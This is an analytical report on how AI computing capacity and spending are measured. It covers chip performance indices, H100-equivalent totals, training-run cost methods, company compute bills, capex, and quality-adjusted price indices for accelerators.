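*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which gives chips a different set of weights. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, based on its speed, memory and links. It assumes agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps and keeps a long record of what it has done. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to the Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

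A GB300 is worth eight H200s on this index, but only 2.5 on 8-bit speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s. Together, these figures would make an H200 worth about three H100s, even though the two chips have the same peak speed.

Memory can matter a lot because a model's weights take up a fixed amount of it, 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, and only the rest can hold users' caches.

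| System | Total memory | Left for caches | Left per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | 78.5 GB |
| 72 GB300s | 20,700 GB | 20,200 GB | 281 GB |

A GB300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, but 16 times as much space for caches. Much of this advantage comes from linking 72 chips in a rack, where they can share one copy of the weights. Nexithon reports that a GB300 in such a rack has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server.

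In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold to date and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its 8-bit throughput grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips accounted for most of the difference between the two growth rates. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the inference capacity but 50% of the 8-bit throughput, as *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports.

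The 4.6-fold growth rate applies only to this kind of work. Epoch AI's earlier model of Kimi K2.6 found that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as computing speed. That model assumed the chips processed every prompt from the beginning, which takes a lot of calculation. When 262,000 tokens are already in the cache, the chips skip most of that calculation and memory matters more. The two studies also cover different periods, so the assumption about caching may not explain the whole difference.

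The index's 90% interval for growth, 4.2- to 5.1-fold, reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. It doesn't cover errors in the performance model, which can be large. When Epoch AI compared its predictions with results for Kimi K3, a newer open model, a GB300's real throughput was about half the predicted figure. The index also leaves out software quality and the efficiency of particular models. The growth rate would stay the same if every chip achieved half its predicted throughput, but if software was less mature for the newest chips than for older ones, usable capacity grew less than 4.6-fold.

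The inference index has grown faster than throughput so far, but a series based on 8-bit speed could grow faster than the index as chips from NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, replace Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates that a Rubin chip has 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300. Its 8-bit rating is 3.5 times as high, while its memory remains 288 gigabytes.

Throughput remains a better measure for training. Epoch AI describes its H100e conversions as most accurate for training, because calculation limits it more often than memory bandwidth does. This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating its own attempts. The more training compute developers devote to reinforcement learning, the more training capacity also depends on memory.

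### Weights from measured workloads

Benchmarks remove the need to model how speed, memory and links combine. In MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, companies measure how long their systems take to train a model to a fixed quality. If a shorter number format makes each training step faster but requires more of them, the measured time includes both effects.

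In the November 2026 round, Rubin chips were up to twice as fast as GB300s, according to NVIDIA results in ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. Rubin's peak ratings are 1.6 times the GB300's at 16 bits, 2.3 times at 4 bits and 3.5 times at 8 bits. The best measured gain is therefore well below the gain in H100e. If software doesn't close the gap, a world total based on 8-bit ratings will overstate the growth in training capacity as Rubin chips spread.

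Such tests are hard to turn into a long series. Hardwareluxx found only one task in the November round that allowed a clean three-way comparison, because companies choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use. NVIDIA's software work also made the same chips 20% to 85% faster, depending on the task. Updating the weights after each round therefore mixes software gains with hardware gains. Keeping the original weights avoids this but leaves older chips with results from outdated software.

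Inference tests give an even wider range. AgentPerf, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts how many coding agents a chip can support while meeting response-time targets. NVIDIA says the test replays recorded coding sessions, with requests averaging about 27,000 tokens. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4. By this measure a GB300 equals 41 H200s, five times the figure from Epoch AI's index. A strict response target can have this effect because a chip that barely meets it scores close to zero, even if it could do more work at slower speeds.

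Measured performance also depends on the number of users. Nexithon Technologies cites an MLCommons test in which a Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 per user. With five requests, it produced only 804 tokens per second, but each user received about 161. A measured weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the length of the requests, the number of users and the response time.

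The next table compares the weights for two changes of generation. Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second comes from ChinaTalk.

| Basis of the weight | One GB300, in H200s | One Rubin GPU, in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak speed | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit peak speed | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| TPP | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Memory size | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Inference Performance Index | 8 | 2.2 |
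| MLPerf Training, best result | – | 2 |
| AgentPerf | 41 | – |

### The world total in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch AI presents this as growth in total capacity, but fitted the trend to the H100e sold in each quarter. Growth in those sales has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

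The stock would rise from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 218 million by the end of 2027 if it kept growing at the older rate of 3.3-fold a year. If annual additions instead grow 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 136 million. The lower forecast fits the most recent figures better, since the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

Published totals for late 2025 and early 2026 also differ. In January 2026, The Decoder reported more than 15 million H100e, based on data that covered only part of the last quarter of 2025. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 gives 17.1 million, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, and Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Calculating growth from totals in the same version of the data avoids mistaking revisions for new capacity.

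Business Today also describes the 17.1 million as a number of GPUs. The mistake made little difference at the time, because the average chip sold until then happened to match about one H100 in performance. It will matter more as newer chips make up more of the total.

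## Putting a dollar figure on compute

"Spending on training compute" can mean at least four different sums, and the largest is more than 800 times the smallest.

| Sum | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | Grok 4, 2025 | $490 million |
| A company's yearly compute bill | OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion |
| Chip purchases | NVIDIA's compute revenue, nine months to October 2025 | $111 billion |
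| Capital spending, including buildings and power equipment | four largest cloud companies, 2025 | about $410 billion |

### The cost of a run on owned chips

A developer that buys chips for a training run still has them afterwards, so charging the whole purchase to one model would overstate its cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charged each run only for the value its chips lost during training. This is the amortised cost, and they calculated it in four steps:

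1. **Purchase cost.** They multiplied the chip's price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.23 for the network between servers.
2. **Value at the start of training.** Better chips make older ones worth less. They assumed that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value a year, or 28%.
3. **Value lost during training.** They multiplied the starting value by the chip-hours, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, and multiplied by 0.322 (0.14 × ln 10), the yearly rate of loss.
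4. **Energy.** They multiplied the servers' power draw by the running time and the price of electricity, with an allowance for cooling.

BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, is a good test because its developers published how many chip-hours its training took. The table is based on the assumptions that training began 1.6 years after the A100 became available and that electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The server factor for the A100 is 1.66.

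| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value at the start | $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.6) | $18,300 |
| Value lost in training | $18,300 × (1,161,261 ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 | $781,000 |
| Electricity | 1,161,261 hours × 0.76 kW × $0.08 | $71,000 |
| **Total** | | **$852,000** |

Cottier and colleagues put the figure at $0.8–0.9 million.

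The purchase cost of the hardware can be far higher than the amortised cost. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million to buy, but the amortised cost of the training run was only an estimated $40 million. The purchase cost indicates how much capital a newcomer would need, and the amortised cost indicates how much of that capital a single model used up.

On average, accelerators made up 44% of the amortised cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. The method leaves out the building and the interest on any loans. For models trained on GPUs, the true cost could be 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. Raising the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year increased costs by only 10%, because faster depreciation increases the loss in value during training but lowers the hardware's value at the start.

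### The cost of a run on rented chips

The second method is simpler:

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues estimated rental costs from the prices that cloud companies offered for three-year commitments, which they thought were closest to what large customers pay. Their estimate for BLOOM was $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour, more than twice the amortised cost. Across all the models, rental estimates were on average about twice the amortised cost. A rental price covers the cloud company's building, staff, idle time and profit as well as the hardware.

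Both methods could be checked against reported costs for only two models. BLOOM's grant and the final run's share of the project's energy imply a cost of about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortised estimate than to the rental one. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training log gives $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate of $1.5 million was closer to that figure than the amortised estimate of $0.7 million.

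In a more recent comparison, renting chips also costs more than owning them. Epoch AI estimates that a US cloud company pays $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run a data centre full of GB200s, including the building. At 2,090 watts per chip, that is about $2.03 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a market rental price of $3.30 per chip-hour in August 2025, about 60% more.

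### Grok 4 by both methods

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, the run cost $490 million. The amortised method gives the same total, of which about $40 million is for an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and the rest is depreciation.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods start from the same chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI. Dividing Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP by those hours gives 565 TFLOP/s per chip, or 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Meta's chips reached 41% when training Llama 3.1 405B. At Meta's speed, training Grok 4 would have taken about 347 million chip-hours, and renting the chips would have cost nearly $700 million.

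The amortised figure also depends on how quickly the chips lose value. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rule, the run would have cost about $330 million if the H100s were bought for $30,000 each and were two years old. Grok 4's cost is therefore better described as several hundred million dollars than as $490 million.

### Why the published growth rate rose from 2.4 to 3.5

Cottier and colleagues fitted a line to the costs of models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest by compute at release.

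| Measure of cost | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| Cloud rental | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Purchase of the hardware | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose cost to Google is uncertain, raises the amortised rate to about threefold.

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard lists growth in training costs as 3.5-fold a year, while another Epoch AI page still lists 2.4-fold. The dashboard doesn't explain the change, but the other page's table of estimated costs points to a likely reason. The following rates come from fitting lines to that table, which runs from GNMT, a 2016 translation model, to Grok 4.

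| Models included | Number | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, from September 2016 | 59 | 2.7× |
| All, from January 2020 | 38 | 4.6× |
| Language models in the top five by compute at release, from January 2020 | 29 | 4.0× |
| The same, without Grok 4 | 28 | 3.7× |

The line is much steeper if it starts in 2020. The dashboard gives the 3.5-fold rate next to its figure for growth in compute since 2020, so the rate probably covers the same period. The 90% interval for the 29 language models, 3.1 to 5.1, includes 3.5.

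Some early game-playing systems were expensive for their time, which flattens the longer trend. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost about $4 million in 2019. The next run in the table to cost more was GPT-3.5, in November 2022. The newer rate therefore does not show that cost growth sped up after Cottier and colleagues finished their study. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of the most expensive run in the table grew about threefold a year.

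Like the compute trend, the cost trend has little data to support it after mid-2025. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The highest cost in Epoch AI's table is Grok 4's, at about $500 million in 2023 dollars.

### What companies pay in a year

A company's compute bill covers everything it runs, including experiments and services for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so most of their compute spending goes to cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

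| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion planned | about $3 billion in Q1, $6 billion in Q2 and $10 billion in Q3 |

Most of these figures come from press reports, and Anthropic's second-quarter figure is planned spending. The growth has been uneven. Anthropic's compute bill rose almost sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, then more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

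Analysts can convert such a bill into computing capacity if they know what the company pays per hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, and that an H100-equivalent cost it $1.95 an hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

For OpenAI, the spending-based estimate can be compared with one based on the electrical power of its data centres. The two nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power. They are further apart for the end of 2024, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. One difficulty is that a yearly spending total does not show how fast the company was spending in December.

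Spending is a poor way to compare two companies' computing capacity. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 but had roughly three quarters as much data-centre power at the end of the year, according to an OpenAI memo. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it also uses many Google and Amazon chips, which cost less than NVIDIA's. Google's own costs are lower still, because it designs its TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin. Epoch AI estimates those costs at under $1 per H100-equivalent-hour.

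Anthropic and OpenAI also account for compute differently. When customers use Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic pays for the computing and includes the cost in its compute bill. When customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft pays for the chips, so the cost does not appear in OpenAI's bill. Epoch AI thinks this difference could change its estimates of the companies' compute by 10–25%.

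A bill can also grow because compute has become scarce. Google agreed to pay SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company, $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, roughly 3.5 times the August 2025 hourly price of a GB200.

### How the bill divides

A developer's compute spending covers research experiments, model training, and inference for customers. Companies usually differ in how they separate research from training, so Epoch AI combines the two as research and development (R&D).

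| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

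The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their IPO prospectuses. Anthropic's figures are less certain because Epoch AI estimated the company's inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, assuming that compute is the entire cost of serving customers.

Released models account for only a small share of even the R&D part. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI classed $3 billion of its 2024 compute spending as training and about $2 billion more as research. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million in total, and GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI assumes that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion.

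Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated each model's training compute and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They then compared the total with the R&D compute spending that each company had disclosed, allowing one quarter between spending and release. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. Z.ai's share does not fit this idea, and the uncertainty for each company is wide.

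These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

The results also suggest that older estimates of development costs were too low for a company like OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, with a median of 2.2. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 was about ten times the cost of its final runs. The ratios are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's spending includes basic research and models it never released.

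A company's compute spending can rise while its largest training run shrinks. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Model development costs include researchers' pay as well as compute. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues calculated that this pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of each model's development cost.

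### Capital spending and what it buys

The largest sums in the news are capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investment memo from May, puts the capex of the four largest cloud companies at about $725 billion in 2026, up 77%, which implies about $410 billion in 2025. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave a figure of nearly $700 billion for 2026 and noted that some of the money goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

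These totals cover more than spending on frontier models, because the companies build data centres for cloud customers and their own products as well as for AI research. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capex that year would support its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

Even in an AI data centre, only part of the money buys accelerators. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a newer estimate of $38 billion up front for a one-gigawatt site, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it.

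The hardware share includes ordinary processors, cables and switches as well as accelerators. A site with one gigawatt for its computing equipment could hold about 478,000 GB200s. At $33,000 to $42,000 each, these would cost $16–20 billion, or 42–53% of the $38 billion. If the four companies spent their entire $725 billion on sites like this, $300–380 billion would go to accelerators. The true amount is lower because they spend some of the money on other things.

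### Committed, paid, expensed and switched on

The same compute can appear in four different years, depending on which event the analyst records.

**Committed** spending is what a company has contracted to pay for future capacity. Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of compute deals within 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. That is about 13 years of spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Payments under such contracts may also start slowly. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in 2025, but Epoch AI calculates that in early 2026 it was paying at most a third of the full yearly rate.

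A company can pay for compute long before it receives it. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a press report that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it in a one-off payment for access to data centres. That payment was larger than the $2.5 billion compute bill reported for the year.

Owners **expense** hardware by spreading its cost over its expected life. xAI's Colossus site took $6 billion of capex in 2024. If the company spread this over six years from September, when the first chips started running, it recorded only about $300 million as an expense that year. Depreciation stays below capex as long as spending keeps growing. Large cloud companies have recently raised their capex by roughly 70% a year. At that pace, a company that writes off its capex evenly over six years would report depreciation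 of about 39% of its current capex.

Installation adds a further delay after the sale. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. New designs can take longer. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200s for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received them. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so money spent on construction in 2026 may not support any computation until 2028.

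For these reasons, dividing one year's capex by the capacity that came into use that year does not give the price of compute. Expenses better match the compute used during a year, while capex and commitments are early signs of future capacity. Commitments are less reliable than capex because companies can delay or renegotiate them.

### When one company rents from another

Adding up spending across companies can count the same chips several times. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The price of those chips appears in NVIDIA's revenue and in SpaceX's capex, and part of it appears again in Anthropic's rent. The rent also includes SpaceX's profit, so subtracting the rent from the total would not leave the cost of the hardware.

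Even a total that covers only rent can count some spending twice. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent others from SpaceX, so adding Anthropic's payments to Google and Google's payments to SpaceX could double-count some of the money.

To avoid this, an analyst has to add up spending at one level only. Chip designers' sales measure purchases of hardware, owners' capex measures investment in data centres, and AI developers' compute bills measure what the final users pay. The third total has to include an estimate for developers inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, which use their parent company's chips and may not pay rent for them.

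The rentals also reduce SpaceXAI's own capacity. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites in mid-2026, but only about 1.1 million were left for SpaceXAI. Starting in October, Google's rental of 110,000 GPUs would take away roughly another 280,000 H100-equivalents if the GPUs are Blackwells.

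## Measuring performance per dollar and adjusting spending for quality

Epoch AI's data imply that an A100 cost about $13,000 in 2022 and a GB300 about $42,000 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. The GB300 cost 3.3 times as much, but it was also a better chip, and how much better depends on the measure.

| Measure | GB300 relative to A100 | The same, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 8.0× | 2.5× |
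| Total processing performance (TPP) | 12× | 3.7× |
| Memory size | 3.6× | 1.1× |

Adjusting for general inflation doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects only for the falling value of the dollar. To turn chip spending into a quantity of computing, an analyst needs a price index that holds quality fixed, also called a deflator. Performance per dollar is the inverse of such an index, so if it rises 49% in a year, the price of a unit of performance falls by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.49, or 33%.

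### Epoch AI's measure

Epoch AI calculates the average for all the chips sold in a quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP of chip *i* × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold)

TPP weights each operation by its number of bits. The data cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Each chip has one representative price throughout, except the H100 and H200, which share a price that falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The prices cover the accelerator but not the rest of the server.

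The next table combines Epoch AI's figures for individual chips. It sets an H100 at its 2025 price to 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

A line fitted to the logarithms of all 12 quarterly values gives growth of 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

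Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The 49% figure averages these two periods and doesn't match the growth rate in either. The 12 quarters also include only one large change of chip generation, so the interval is a poor guide to future growth, which depends on when the next generation arrives and what it costs. In the last quarter of 2025, when most buyers had already switched, average performance per dollar rose by less than 3%.

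Studies covering longer periods find somewhat lower rates. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that performance per dollar of AI accelerators doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 41% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked NVIDIA's best data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Its 16-bit speed grew 69% a year and its launch price 23%, so speed per dollar grew 37% a year. Memory size and bandwidth per dollar each grew less than 6% a year, so a developer whose work is limited by memory has gained far less per dollar than the speed figures suggest.

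### Number formats, price definitions and margins

Part of the 49% comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 has 1.5 times the TPP of the GB200 but the same 8-bit speed. Counting only the GB300's 8-bit speed lowers the fitted growth rate to 40% a year, and average performance per dollar then doesn't rise in the last quarter of 2025. By this measure, a GB300 offers 12% less performance per dollar than a GB200 because it costs more.

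The prices are also not directly comparable across companies. NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei mainly sell to outside customers, so Epoch AI uses their sale prices, which include the designer's profit. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners.

A shift in spending from NVIDIA to Google can therefore look like technical progress. If buyers had moved 10% of all chip spending from GB300s to Google's TPU v6e in the last quarter of 2025, average performance per dollar would have been 15% higher without any new chips or price cuts. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and recording those chips at their sale price would instead lower the average.

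So far this has hardly affected the trend. Fitting a line to the A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 alone gives growth of 48% a year, almost the same as for all 24 chips. The mixed price definitions distort comparisons between designers much more than they distort growth from 2023 to 2025.

Even with a consistent set of sale prices, performance per dollar does not measure technical progress alone, because profit margins change. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a gross margin of 75%. If competition cut the margin to 60%, the price would fall to $25,000 and performance per dollar would rise by 60%, even though the chip's performance and production cost had not changed.

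Changes in markups have also affected the prices of ordinary processors. The working paper *Why are semiconductor prices falling so fast?* found that Intel's markups shrank substantially between 1993 and 1999, and attributed about 3.5 percentage points of a 24% average price decline to that decrease. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) likewise found that swings in chip prices reflected both markups and production costs.

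### An 18-fold spread between chips

Buyers in the same quarter paid very different amounts for the same rated performance. The table shows Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2025, with approximate prices worked out from the chips' ratings.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Approximate price | Price basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.32 | $12,000 | sale |
| NVIDIA H100/H200 | 0.99 | $26,000 | sale |
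| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.75 | $37,000 | sale |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.32 | $42,000 | sale |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.35 | $4,000 | procurement |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.84 | $4,100 | procurement |

The TPU v6e offers 18 times as much performance per dollar as the H20, but much of that gap is due to margin. If Google sold the v6e at a 75% gross margin, roughly what NVIDIA earns, the price would be about $16,500 and performance per dollar would fall to 1.46. The v6e would then offer less than five times as much performance per dollar as the H20, and less than either Blackwell chip.

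Export rules explain much of the rest. The H20, NVIDIA's cut-down chip for China, cost almost half as much as an H100 despite having only 15% of its peak speed. Chinese customers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, because they had few alternatives and because TPP understates how useful the H20 is for serving models. NVIDIA cut the chip's arithmetic speed much more than its memory.

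Software also affects what buyers will pay. A company whose programs run on NVIDIA's software would have to adapt and test them before using a TPU, and might at first reach a smaller share of the chip's peak speed. Buyers pay NVIDIA's higher price partly to avoid that work. Peak performance per dollar omits these differences, so the 18-fold spread does not mean that H20 buyers could have bought 18 times as much useful computing for the same money.

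### How price indices treat a new generation

Government statisticians face the same problem with computers, cars and many other products. They usually compare the prices of identical items over time and combine the price changes. An invented example with two chips shows how the standard methods work. The new chip is 2.5 times as fast as the old one.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
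| Old chip: price | $30,000 | $28,000 | $26,000 |
| Old chip: units sold | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| New chip: price | not on sale | $40,000 | $38,000 |
| New chip: units sold | 0 | 20 | 90 |

The matched-model method compares prices only for chips that were on sale in both years. Between Year 1 and Year 2 it gives a price fall of 6.7%, all from the old chip. It leaves out the new chip until Year 3, when there is an earlier price to compare with.

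Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices differ in how they weight price changes. A Laspeyres index measures how the cost of the earlier year's purchases has changed. The 80 old and 20 new chips bought in Year 2 would cost 6.6% less in Year 3. A Paasche index uses the later year's purchases. The 10 old and 90 new chips bought in Year 3 cost 5.2% less than they would have in Year 2. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, which gives a fall of 5.9%.

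A Laspeyres index that kept the Year 1 quantities would never include the new chip, because nobody bought it that year. Statisticians therefore calculate an index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiply the results, which is called chaining. This includes the new chip from its second year, but still omits whatever buyers gained when it first appeared.

**Hedonic regression.** This method estimates how prices depend on characteristics such as speed and memory. A simple version is

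log price = a + b × log performance + d × (1 in Year 2, 0 in Year 1)

Here *b* is the value the market puts on performance, and *d* is the price change that performance does not explain. Statisticians can also use the regression to estimate what a new product would have cost before it existed. Rodriguez (2026) describes indices that use such estimates. A hedonic Paasche index includes products that have just entered the market, and a hedonic Laspeyres index includes products that have just left it.

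If prices in Year 1 had been proportional to speed, the new chip would have cost $75,000 that year. The Paasche index can then include the new chip's fall in price from $75,000 to $40,000. At Year 1 prices, the purchases made in Year 2 would have cost $3.9 million. Buyers paid $3.04 million, so the index falls by 22%.

The next table compares the methods with Epoch AI's approach, which divides total spending by total performance.

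| Method | Year 1 to 2 | Year 2 to 3 | Both years, chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model Laspeyres | −6.7% | −6.6% | −12.8% |
| Matched-model Paasche | −6.7% | −5.2% | −11.5% |
| Matched-model Fisher | −6.7% | −5.9% | −12.1% |
| Fisher with a hedonic price for the new chip | −14.7% | −5.9% | −19.7% |
| Spending per unit of performance | −22.1% | −33.0% | −47.8% |

Between Year 2 and Year 3, neither chip's price fell by more than about 7%, yet spending per unit of performance fell by a third because buyers switched to the new chip. Whether that switch counts as a price fall depends on whether a unit of performance is equally useful in both chips. Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) show that an average selling price measures inflation reliably only when the goods it covers are homogeneous. Epoch AI's measure is an average selling price that treats bit-operations per second as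 the good. It correctly describes how much rated performance the money bought, but it is a good deflator only if TPP captures most of what buyers value.

### What older computer studies found

A matched-model index can capture the whole gain from a new generation if sellers cut the prices of old products to compete. In the example, the old chip's price would have to fall to $16,000 in Year 2 to match the new chip's price per unit of performance, and the index would then fall by 47% at once. A Federal Reserve (2026) note on software prices likewise explains that the method captures the quality of new versions through discounts on existing ones, and relies on competition to produce those discounts.

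Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (*How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, 2017) found that over the 2000s Intel's posted processor prices became much less likely to fall as a chip aged. Between 2009 and 2013, the official US producer price index for microprocessors, which used matched models, fell only 6% a year, while the researchers' preferred hedonic index fell 42% a year.

NVIDIA's prices pose a similar problem. In Epoch AI's data, the price of an H100 fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, although by 2025 a GB200 offered about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. A matched-model index would record little more than that 13% fall.

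Whether hedonic regression adjusts correctly for quality depends on the data and the characteristics it includes. In 2025 a GB200 had 2.5 times the TPP of an H100 but cost only 1.4 times as much. A regression that estimated the value of performance from those two prices would rate the GB200 as only 1.4 times as good, and would show no fall in quality-adjusted prices beyond the fall in the H100's own price. TPP may exaggerate the GB200's advantage, or the H100's price may have been out of date. The second explanation fits the fall in spending on H100s and H200s from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

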